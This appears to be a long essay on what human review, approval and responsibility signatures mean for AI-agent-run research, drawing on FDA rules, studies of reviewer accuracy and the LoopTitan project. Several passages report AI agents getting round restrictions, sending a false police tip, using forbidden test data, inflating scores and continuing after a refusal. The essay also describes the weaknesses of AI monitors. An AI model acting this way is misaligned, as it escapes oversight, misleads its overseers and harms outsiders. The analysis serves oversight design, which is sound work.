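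In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much an auditor's accuracy depends on having a project's records. They took 50 claims from the final report of an agent-run project and falsified 25, for instance by inflating a result or deleting a stated limitation. An AI auditor then tried to pick out the false ones, and was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops if the auditor misses false claims or flags true ones. The auditor scored 0.965 with the project's full records and 0.268 with the report alone, well below the 0.667 it would have got by calling every claim false. Most of the falsified claims looked fine in the report. A reviewer who has read only the report has checked that it is coherent, and should write that.

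An abstract can mislead even when every number in the paper is correct. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five studies that agents designed, ran and wrote up. The reviewer reran the studies and reproduced the numbers in all five first drafts, but four of the drafts still needed major revision. In the worst case, the agent's planned control runs, which used scrambled inputs and other random seeds, changed the outcome as much as the real inputs did. Before seeing any results, the agent had written a rule for how to qualify its claim if this happened, but it didn't follow the rule in the abstract.

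The drafts then changed in response to 40 findings, all adopted at least in part, and nobody reviewed the final versions. The reviewer's signature would therefore have covered only the drafts. A review line needs to include the hash or version number of what the reviewer read.

### Rerunning the work

A reviewer of computational work can repeat the experiment exactly, which Osei usually can't. Different ways of repeating it test different things. Rerunning the analysis scripts on the stored logs tests the tables. Repeating one training run with the recorded code, settings and seed shows whether the run as recorded gives the reported score. Using a new seed tests whether the score was luck. Writing a fresh program from the specification takes the most work, and it is the only one of these checks likely to expose a fault in the agent's code.

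*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes using AI agents to check the reproducibility of papers before a conference published them. For each of 133 tables and figures in 36 papers, authors declared which command should reproduce it and what might prevent that. Agents then ran the code, and people decided which problems to raise.

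Of the 133 checks, 85 were unsuccessful, but 68 of those gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, some data can't leave the institution that holds it, and some experiments take too long to repeat. So a failed rerun is weak evidence against a result. The reviewer can also make a mistake. Dong and colleagues mention another conference whose organisers withdrew an accusation after finding that the rerun had compared running times in different units.

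Of the 48 successful checks, three still needed a clarification or a repair. A check can also succeed without rerunning the experiment, because a script may rebuild a table from numbers the authors saved earlier. The reviewer should record where the rerun began. "Rebuilt the main table from the stored logs" and "retrained the winning model from the stored code" are both fair descriptions of a rerun, but the second involves far more work.

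A faithful rerun also repeats the original mistakes. In Zimmer and colleagues' project, the agent changed the number of evaluation samples, and every rerun would have reproduced the resulting inflated score. Laboratories could follow the kernel developers and list reruns on a separate line from the review of code and records.

### Sixty records out of five hundred

Suppose that an agent's project has left 500 run records. A reviewer picks 60 at random, compares each with the agent's results table and finds no discrepancy. If $D$ of the 500 records are bad, the chance that his sample contained none of them is

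$$P(\text{none found}) = \binom{500-D}{60} \Big/ \binom{500}{60}.$$

With 23 bad records, this chance is 4.9 per cent. With 22 it is 5.6 per cent. The reviewer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 22 of the records are bad, an error rate of 4.4 per cent. (The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of records opened, which gives 5 per cent here.)

The same sample could easily miss a small number of bad records. With $D = 5$, the formula gives a 53 per cent chance that the reviewer missed all five. If only one record is bad, he had a 12 per cent chance of opening it. His clean sample is therefore good evidence that errors aren't widespread, but poor evidence that there are none. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of five bad records, he would have to open 225.

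The calculation assumes that he draws the sample himself, or has a program draw it, after the agent has finished and can no longer edit the records. It also assumes that he draws from the scheduler's list of jobs, because the agent's own table may leave runs out, and that he recognises every bad record in the sample. If he notices only half of them, the upper limit on the error rate roughly doubles, to about 10 per cent, and his chance of catching one of the five falls to about 27 per cent.

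Some records also matter more than others. If the headline result is an average over five runs, the reviewer should open all five and sample from the other 495. A fault that affects every run in the same way, such as a broken evaluation script, won't show up as a discrepancy however many runs he opens.

He could honestly sign this:

- Reviewed by: P. Novak, 12 November, 15:40
- "I drew 60 of the 500 run records at random from the scheduler's job list. In each, I compared the settings, data hash and final score with the agent's results table, and found no discrepancy. A sample of this size would miss five bad records about half the time. I did not read the other 440 records or the evaluation code."

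Few reviews are documented in this much detail, but the one in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) comes close. The paper describes a system of agents that gathers and combines published studies. It reports that the developers checked 30 papers at each stage of the finished pipeline. They call this "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study" and say they did it themselves, without independent raters. If 30 randomly chosen papers contain no errors, up to about one in ten of the rest could still contain one.

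### How much people find

Peer reviewers miss most errors even in ordinary manuscripts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite two trials with planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine.

People did much worse on an agent's paper in a small experiment by Queen and colleagues. An agent had written up its own project on predicting the effects of mutations in proteins, and the researchers planted 36 errors in the paper, leaving out any that were too obvious or that nobody could find in the time allowed. Four reviewers got the paper, the code and an hour, and were told not to use AI. They reported 21 problems in total, one of which matched a planted error. Another four also got the agent's saved records and an AI auditor that could search them and answer questions. They found an average of 3.5 planted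 errors each.

Each group had four people, so the exact ratio means little. The second group had both the records and the AI, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults that nobody had planted. Still, a reviewer in the first group could truthfully have signed "I reviewed this paper against its code" on a paper with at least 35 false statements. Even the better-equipped reviewers found fewer than one planted error in ten. Knowing that each review took an hour would help a reader.

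Outside experiments, reviewers may not be reading at all. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose technical director had told them to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) between January 2024 and April 2026. Output doubled, and by the end AI had written about nine in ten of the changes. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

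The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share of all pull requests that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from roughly 44 to 31 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the extra work went into approvals without comment, which doubled in number.

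A careful reviewer may approve a change silently because they have nothing to add. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that reviewers weren't approving disastrous changes. But reversals are a crude measure, as He and colleagues say, and miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may have changed less. Someone judging a signature can learn no more from a silent approval than from the second nurse's initials on a chart.

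### Two months to notice a false tip

A review can be thorough but come too late or examine the wrong thing. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases it got round a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police system marked it as spam. According to Fortune's October report, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

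Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The case still matters for reviewers because they usually look at an evaluation's scores, and the false tip was an action. Every number in a run's results could be correct even if the agent was writing to strangers. Someone who signs for an agent's run records should state whether they checked what the agent did outside the experiment, such as which websites it contacted and which files it changed elsewhere.

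The date of the review also matters. If a reviewer reads the records the morning after the run, the laboratory can still withdraw a message or stop the agent before it repeats the action. An equally careful review two months later can only establish what happened. A form that shows the dates of both the run and the review lets a reader see the delay.

### Letting another AI do the reading

Most software developers already use AI in some part of reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed had used it to understand a proposed change, and only 1 per cent had no experience of AI in review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that an automated reviewer examined rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

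The case for using an AI reviewer is strong. It can open all 500 records, which removes the sampling problem, and it will read the evaluation code, which people tend to skip. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system found 71. Human reviewers found a much smaller share in both trials, although the papers and errors were different. In Queen and colleagues' own project, an AI auditor discovered that the research agent had downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict, against instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers went back to the last clean copy and reran all later work with tighter controls.

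AI reviewers have characteristic weaknesses, and a person who relies on one needs to know them.

They are poor at noticing what is missing. Between them, the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Queen and colleagues saw something similar when running their auditor on another agent's disorganised files. Someone had removed from the report a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the removal. Completeness, the second of the three criteria in the drug rule, is therefore the one to check by other means, such as comparing the number of jobs on the scheduler's list with the number in the report.

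An AI reviewer's verdict can contradict its findings. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Haiku, one of the models tested, accepted 28 faulty patches at its high effort setting, though it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would have passed all 28 patches.

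False alarm rates for AI reviewers vary widely. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study in which AI reviewers found nearly every planted flaw in statistical scripts but also objected to between 17 and 50 per cent of the correct scripts. At those rates, someone reviewing 500 records, five of them bad, would have to work through between 84 and 248 groundless complaints. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports far fewer false alarms on a different task, judging whether reproductions of machine learning results were valid. Two people checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid. The reported precision and recall imply that the AI auditor Codex caught 31 of these and Claude caught 24, with four false alarms each.

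A second AI reviewer helps less than a second independent person would, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. Litvak's pooled result is more encouraging, perhaps because he combined lists of errors instead of counting votes. Choosing a reviewer model from a different company than the agent's takes little effort and is probably worth it. *AutoAnalysis* used a Claude model to audit a pipeline built on GPT models.

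*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. It quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the first. The paper proposes that independent auditors pick pieces of research and require the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, development of that piece would stop until they can.

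This seems too strong for some kinds of review. Comparing 500 scores with a table takes patience but little understanding, and a reviewer can let software do it without weakening the review, provided they know exactly what the software compared. The claim does seem right for the code and the conclusion. Whether an experiment supports its claim is a judgement, and a person who passes on a model's judgement hasn't made their own. Bodkin and colleagues also expect that people will read more carefully if they know an audit may come, and cite an older experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked the automation more.

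When an AI has done the reading, the person's signature covers the instructions they gave it and whatever they examined themselves. Novak's entry might become:

- Records read by: AI reviewer, all 500, 12 November (model version, instructions and full output attached)
- Flagged: 35 records
- Examined by: P. Novak, 13 November, all 35 flagged records and 60 drawn at random from the other 465
- "Of the 35, 31 were real discrepancies, listed below. I found none in the 60. I did not read the evaluation code, and nor did the AI reviewer."

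Novak includes the 60 unflagged records to look for problems the AI reviewer missed, because checking only flagged records would show him its false alarms but not its misses. The sample is small, so if the AI had missed only one bad record, he would have had a 13 per cent chance of finding it. He should open those 60 before he reads the AI's comments on them. Otherwise he is in the position of the Sydney nurses who heard the first nurse's answer before they checked the dose.

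If Novak read only the AI's summary, "reviewed by P. Novak" would be false under a heading that means he reviewed the original records. He could sign to say that he ran the AI reviewer and read its summary. In a drug laboratory, that signature wouldn't satisfy 211.194(a)(8), which requires a second person.

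## Signing to approve and to take responsibility

Novak's entry describes what he and his AI reviewer found in the records. It doesn't specify what the laboratory may do with the result, or whom to ask if one of the 500 runs later turns out to be wrong. Forms often cover both with a single "approved by" line, and people afterwards disagree about what the signer agreed to.

An approver uses her authority to decide to start forty runs, pay for them or release a number, and her part ends with that decision. Someone who takes responsibility does most of her work later, if something goes wrong, and needn't have done or seen the experiment. The manager of a computing cluster can approve an agent's runs without having to explain the results, and a professor can answer for a study whose launch she never approved.

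### Who may approve and who answers

Under 21 CFR 211.22, every drug maker must have a quality control unit. Paragraph (c) makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, and paragraph (a) gives it the authority to approve or reject the drug itself. Both paragraphs include the power to reject, which a person needs in order to approve a document rather than just pass it along.

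Part 11 also requires the software to let only authorised people sign. In its 1997 preamble, FDA suggested that a firm could link each record to a code for the job titles or departments entitled to sign it. Such a system would stop Ruiz from releasing a batch, but it couldn't detect whether Lindqvist had thought about the release before she signed. When someone signs several records in one session, Part 11 requires full credentials for the first and at least one personal component, such as a password, for each of the others. Each signature therefore takes a separate act, which may last only two seconds.

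Section 11.10(j) requires firms to write policies holding people responsible for their electronic signatures. The proposed text used "liable", but FDA agreed with commenters who preferred "responsible" because the word sounded more positive and allowed a wider range of discipline (comment 88). Other commenters wanted people held responsible only for deliberate falsification, in case a thief used their signature (comment 89). FDA refused to add an exception because it wanted to deter people from falsely claiming mistakes, but it accepted that a firm could reasonably reduce or waive discipline for someone who was not at fault and did not know what had happened. A researcher whose agent signed with her login would have trouble claiming that, because she gave the agent the login.

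In comment 90, someone asked FDA to extend the duty to business entities. FDA declined because only individuals apply signatures. So "Approved by the Evaluation Team" is not a signature in this sense, and a reader with a question can't tell which team member to ask. (The company is still answerable in other ways, such as through FDA warning letters.) An AI agent can't take on the duty either because, as King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, it can't compensate anyone it has harmed.

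A user's name on a cluster's job list doesn't show that the user approved the job either. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for shared scientific computers in which every job an agent submits carries the user's identity and privileges, and the user uses separate controls to approve actions that change something.

### Whether signing makes people more honest

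One commenter on 11.10(j) argued that the policy wouldn't deter falsification, because nobody can regulate honesty. FDA agreed that a regulation can't ensure honesty, but thought employees needed strong policies to understand how serious it is to falsify an electronic record.

For some years psychology seemed to offer more reason for optimism. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, reported that people told the truth more often if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Its evidence came from laboratory experiments and from car insurance customers' declarations of how far they had driven. Government agencies began moving signature lines to the top of their forms.

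In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues, Kristal and Whillans, reported that they could not reproduce the effect. They ran five variations on the experiment with 4,559 people in all, then closely repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with 1,235 people. Signing first made no difference in any of the six experiments. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

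The failed replications are strong evidence that moving the signature line doesn't help. They don't show whether signing makes people more honest than not signing, because they tested where on the form to sign. The participants were reporting facts about themselves, such as their own test scores, whereas an approver decides on somebody else's work. A little evidence, such as the older experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, suggests that accountability changes behaviour. It is safer to assume that a signature doesn't affect the signer's honesty and to value it because it lets others trace a decision to a person.

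### A drug maker that relied on its agents

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April 2026, after an October 2025 inspection of a small Michigan company that made homeopathic products, including treatments for shingles and genital herpes. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the agency had cited a drug maker under its manufacturing rules for improper reliance on AI.

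The company had told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with the regulations. The agents wrote its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the instructions for making each product. Nobody reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, and FDA called that failure a violation of 211.22(c) without needing to show that any particular document was wrong.

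The inspectors also found that the company had sold its products without process validation, which is proof that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The company said it hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. Signing each of the agent's documents wouldn't have solved that problem, since none of them covered validation. To notice the omission, the approver would have needed to know the rules independently of the agent.

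The company has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, FDA requires "an authorized human representative" of the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. That person would need the authority both to examine the document and to approve its use. The agency did not forbid AI, and a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes it.

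Purolea is weak evidence of how AI affects a competent company. Inspectors also saw insects and filth, the company released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit hadn't made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records before release. The company would probably have received a warning letter even if it hadn't used AI. The case still shows that, in FDA's view, an agent's draft has no standing until an authorised person has approved it.

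### Approval before the work

Someone who approves an experiment before it starts can know the question, the specification, the budget and what the agent is allowed to access or change, but not what the agent will do within those limits. They don't know the result either, which helps because nobody can yet adjust the plan to suit it.

A chemistry laboratory in Toronto has built this kind of approval into its software. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that decides which samples to measure next on a real instrument. The laboratory used it to find which of six oxidants, and what amount, best turned a simple compound into a dye. People prepared 28 wells on a plate, and the agent chose the order of measurement, ran the instrument and interpreted the results.

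Before that, the researcher says what she wants and the agent drafts a set of limits. A card on screen then shows the objective, the wells the agent may use, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections (one injection is one measurement), and the researcher presses Approve or Deny. She also has to turn on a separate switch before the agent can act. After that, nobody signs anything further, and the software checks each request against the approved limits. The agent can't approve its own campaign, exceed the budget or delete records. Because the agent writes the objective from the researcher's message, she needs to check that it matches what she meant.

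One approval covered 20 injections. The researcher's longest gap between messages was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The software refused or postponed 12 requests over the campaign, mostly because of traffic problems such as a full queue. In one case, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had turned on the switch for it.

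About 20 minutes after she approved the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without an approval. She had the authority to raise it, and the campaign finished with exactly 20 injections, but a later reader would find an approval for 20, a limit of 30, and no signature for the change. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign, 11 of them before anyone had approved it. Liu and colleagues report all this themselves and list the missing amendment step as a limitation. A change to an approved plan needs its own signature and date, even when the person who approved the plan makes the change.

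The budget also affected how the agent searched the plate. The laboratory replayed the stored measurements to the agent with different limits. With tight budgets, the agent chose promising wells and usually reached the best one at about its seventh injection. When it had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. That happened in only one run with the full budget, so it may not hold in general. Still, an approver who doubles a budget as a precaution may change how the agent runs the experiment as well as how much it costs.

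The software's checks covered operations, such as keeping the agent from overfilling the queue, but not chemistry. They could not stop the agent from proposing a dangerous reaction, so the person who pressed Approve had to judge the danger without their help.

For a machine learning experiment, the card would need the specification's hash, the number of runs and computing hours, the data and machines the agent may use, whether it has internet access, and when it must stop. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) adds the expected outcomes, the uncertainty and the alternatives, and warns against showing the approver "a polished high-level summary" in place of the details. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a research system with separate human approvals for the topic, the idea and the experiment, and two more before anything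 leaves the system. Each approval leaves an entry with the decider's name, the time, the reason, the scope, and the version and hash of what they approved. Ordinary forms leave out the reason, which is the first thing a reader will look for when checking whether someone actually made a decision.

### Approval after the work

By the time of release, the approver can know the results, the list of runs and what the reviewer examined. But she can't undo the agent's exposure to the test data, recover the money spent, or recall any message the agent sent to a stranger. She can still decide whether to release the result, and with what warnings.

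On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had started from about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company took down three of the manuscripts in under 24 hours.

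According to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of one sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a related construction. OpenAI explained the flaw in each withdrawn paper. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof and in one to update a citation. In total, it withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts after readers had had only three days to examine them.

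Somebody at OpenAI decided to post the collection of 722 manuscripts. Reading them all at one hour each, which is very little for a research proof, would take one person 18 working weeks. A single approver could hardly have vouched for every proof, though a team and software could have checked many of them. But the approver could honestly have approved posting the manuscripts for others to examine, with a promise to correct or withdraw any that failed. A spokesperson described the company's practice to the press in similar terms. Approving this is reasonable if the collection is clearly labeled as work for others to examine.

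Releasing hundreds of files at once also leaves much of the checking to other people. A group of professional mathematicians, quoted by 金融界, objected that nobody in their field had asked for the work and that posting more than 700 files at once was a show of power. Whoever approves a release of this size should consider how much of the readers' time it will take.

Even a careful approver who checked the files one at a time would have had trouble with the two dependent manuscripts, because their only errors were in the material they borrowed. Agent-run experiments have the same weakness when ten conclusions depend on one evaluation script. The approver should know which results share code or data before she releases any of them.

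| | Approval before the first run | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| The approver can know | The question, specification, budget and permissions | The results, the list of runs and what the reviewer examined |
| She can't know | What the agent will do within its limits | Which errors the review missed |
| She can still change | Any part of the plan | Whether to release, and with what warnings |
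| The signature is empty if | She read only the agent's summary of the plan | She would have signed whatever the result was |

### How often people say yes

Agents that write code often ask permission, for example to run a command or delete a file. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which has the largest set of figures on how users respond. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

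To find out what happens when a command is harmful, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that Anthropic had built blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The comparison may make the check look better than it is, because the testers had none of their own files at stake and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with the check. These caveats less easily explain why refusals declined over a session.

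*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who work with coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did so more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more. The sample wasn't representative, and respondents were describing their own habits.

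Reviewing habits also change with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on individual lines. The approval rate rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, so better agents probably don't explain the increase. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline.

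Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, watched the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. An approver who objects to the aim has to say so, because the agent may treat a refusal as covering only that step.

Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some may have rejected a plan because that was the easiest way to ask for a change, but asking for a change is also a decision. This suggests that a person should approve the plan and its limits, as in the Toronto laboratory, and that software should enforce the limits at each step. King makes a similar point about automated science in general, that having a person approve every machine action may slow the work without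 making it more reliable. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the individual actions.

### The approver in name only

This strengthens an old complaint about putting a named person at the end of an automated process. If the agent has done everything and the person just clicks Approve, the record looks the same as if she had reviewed the work. King writes that a nominal approver can create "an illusion of accountability without genuine review". That illusion can itself do harm, because people who later rely on the record may check less once they see her name, and she takes the blame for faults she had no chance of finding.

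*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) lists ways this happens: a recommendation takes effect by default because nobody stopped it, the approver can't question it, or the record shows who signed but not which reasons they accepted.

King replies that the person must have adequate information, time, authority and competence to intervene. Each condition rules out some signatures that would look fine on a form.

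An approver lacks information if she has seen only the agent's account of the work, especially if she can't see what is uncertain. A laboratory can check whether she had enough time as one could for the 722 manuscripts, by dividing the hours she had by the number of things she approved. She has authority if she can refuse and her refusal stops the work. A title isn't enough if the paper is due at midnight and everyone knows that she will sign. Purolea lacked competence, and so does an approver who learned everything she knows about the experiment from the agent.

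A reader who suspects that an approver signs without deciding can check the record for refusals. If she has approved 200 releases in a row without asking for a change or raising a question, they may all have been good, but it's more likely that she wasn't deciding. The test is crude, and a quota of refusals would make it useless.

Even approvers who try may make decisions worse. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were most common in tasks that involved making decisions. A diligent approver may therefore overrule a machine that was right. Software should check whether a command is dangerous or a score matches the log if it does so better than a person. But releasing a result also means accepting a risk for other people, and accuracy doesn't determine who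 may accept that risk.

The complaint holds for any signature that fails King's conditions, but that doesn't mean every process needs an approver who meets them. A laboratory that produces more results than anyone can consider can have a named person approve a release rule, such as that a result goes to the shared page when a rerun from stored code reproduces it. Each result would then carry the line "Released automatically under rule 4, approved by P. Novak, 2 November", which would be less reassuring than a personal approval but true.

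### Answering for work that someone else did

In the warning letter, FDA also reminded Purolea's owner that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, which remains responsible for the quality of its drugs whatever its agreement with the contractor. The owner of a drug company is therefore responsible for tablets made by strangers in a factory she may never have visited. If she can take responsibility for a contractor's work, a researcher can in principle take responsibility for an agent's.

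King thinks it too simple to hold the scientist who presses the last button responsible for everything. The model's developer may know of a fault that users can't see, and an institution may let an agent run without assigning anyone to watch it. He would assign responsibility according to control, knowledge, the power to prevent harm and formal duties. Before putting an autonomous system to work, an institution should write down who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors it, who can suspend it, who verifies the conclusions, who investigates failures and who reports them.

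The two positions are more compatible than they seem. An outsider who finds an error wants one name and doesn't care how the laboratory divides the blame. The person named needs King's list, because she will have to get answers from the others in the laboratory. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* sets a sensible limit, arguing that having her reconstruct every operation of the model would be neither feasible nor necessarily informative. She does need to be able to find out what happened when someone asks.

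To keep her word, she must be able to open the logs, stop the agent, correct the report and withdraw it. If the run records are on an account that closes when the project ends, she will be promising answers that she can't give. Haddad might sign this:

- Responsible: M. Haddad, 13 November, 11:20
- "An AI agent carried out the runs. I will answer questions about this study, and correct or withdraw it if it is wrong. I have access to the specification, code, logs and job list, and will keep them for five years."

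She does not claim there to have checked the result. A reader who wants to know whether anyone did has to look at the review line and, if there was no review, may reasonably wonder why she is willing to answer for the study.

Responsibility for a run can pass to someone else when the signer leaves the laboratory. If Haddad takes another job in the spring, a colleague can accept the responsibility from a stated date by signing his own name, once he has checked that he can open the files. Her signature should stay on the record above his. If she leaves and nobody signs beneath it, a reader who writes to the laboratory about run 9 will get no answer.

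## A worked example: the signatures one agent-run study can support

Haddad's fourteen runs are invented, so their record can contain whatever the signer needs, but real records have gaps. In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which researchers set the questions while AI agents wrote the code, reviewed it and ran the experiments. They published the project's record with the paper, so we can check line by line what a researcher could honestly have put on a signature form.

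The project tested a looped design for mixture-of-experts language models. Each layer of such a model holds many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. A looped version runs some layers twice with the same stored numbers. Other groups had reported that looping improves these models without using more resources. Tian and colleagues found that looping itself contributed almost nothing, and that the gains came from changes that usually accompany it, such as a deeper and narrower network.

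Researchers and agents worked in the issues (dated discussion threads) of one repository on GitHub, a website that hosts code. In 36 days they produced 12 studies and 482 run records, 31 of them from failed or killed runs.

Each study has a specification that lists the models to compare and the only differences allowed between them. It also lists the settings that all runs share, with a reason for each, and the settings that may vary, with a rule for each. It defines what will count as an answer and limits the GPU hours the study may use (a GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). In 11 of the 12 studies, the project also registered predictions before it had results.

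### Four decisions kept for people

The project reserved four decisions for the researchers:

- Starting new work or changing approved work, including any change to what a study compares or holds fixed.
- Merging a change, which makes it part of the shared code.
- Launching runs that would take a study over its budget. Before each launch, the project adds up the GPU hours already used, including those of failed runs.
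- Concluding a study.

The researchers "took or delegated" each of these decisions, so a reader can't assume that a person made every one. Tian and colleagues give three conditions for delegating a merge: the delegation must be written in the issue, the newest review must pass the latest version of the code, and the change must not touch anything protected. Configurations (the settings for each run), data, evaluation and the project's own rules are protected.

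When an agent reaches one of these decisions, it has to stop and give the researchers its evidence, at most three options and a recommendation. This saves them time but also makes it easy to accept the recommendation out of habit. The researchers recorded their decisions and reasons as comments on the issues, so a sceptic could count how often they chose something other than the recommendation, but Tian and colleagues don't report that count.

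### The study of 3 November

One study examined how much of the gain came from the network's shape. Its specification and four predictions appeared on GitHub on 3 November 2026 at 10:28 UTC. The researchers gave the instruction to merge the study's eight configurations. By 13:42 all eight runs had started, and a program called the checker had compared them with the specification. All eight finished, using 315 of the 640 budgeted GPU hours, or about five hours per run on eight GPUs. The checker printed "no deviation".

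The checker is useful to a signer because it ignores the agent's report. It reads each run's record, including its settings, code version and hashes, and matches the run to a model in the specification. Then it lists every difference the specification didn't declare, every fixed setting that a run changed or didn't record, runs that match no model or more than one, and models that have no run. It examines all the runs together, so it can detect one that differs from the rest, which a reviewer opening records one at a time might miss.

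The checker can't stop anything, however. When it finds a problem, the project's rules tell the agents to stop any run that breaks a fixed setting and to take undeclared differences to the researchers. The LoopTitan arrangement therefore works only if the agents obey, and the study of 3 November didn't test that because the checker found nothing. In the Toronto chemistry laboratory, by contrast, Liu and colleagues had software outside the agent's control validate every submission against the approved limits.

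### What a researcher could sign

Here is a form for that study, with the vague wording people often use beside wording the evidence could support. "I" is a hypothetical researcher who approved the specification, looked through the list of runs and read the checker's output, but did nothing more. Each line would also need a name and the time of signing.

| Line | Vague wording | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|
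| Specified | "Designed by the LoopTitan team" | "I approved the specification published on 3 November at 10:28 UTC." |
| Performed | "Experiments by the authors" | "AI agents (model and version) ran all eight runs. I checked that each one finished and left a test score." |
| Recorded | "Data recorded by the team" | "The launch program wrote the run records. I counted eight for this study." |
| Reviewed | "Reviewed, no deviation" | "The checker compared all eight run records with the specification and found no deviation. I read its output, not the records." |
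| Witnessed | "Witnessed by a colleague" | Leave blank, unless somebody watched a step or a rerun. |
| Approved | "Approved" | "I approved the specification, its budget of 640 GPU hours and the merge of its eight configurations. I did not approve each launch." |
| Responsible | "The authors take responsibility" | "I will answer questions about this study, and correct or withdraw it if it is wrong. I have access to the code, run records and saved models." |

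**Specified.** A researcher could sign this line. GitHub's date on the issue supports the signature, and it is better evidence than a date in a Git commit because GitHub uses its own clock. But the paper says that researchers "wrote or approved" each specification, without saying which they did here or who drafted the predictions. A researcher who claimed to have written this one would need evidence that only the project has.

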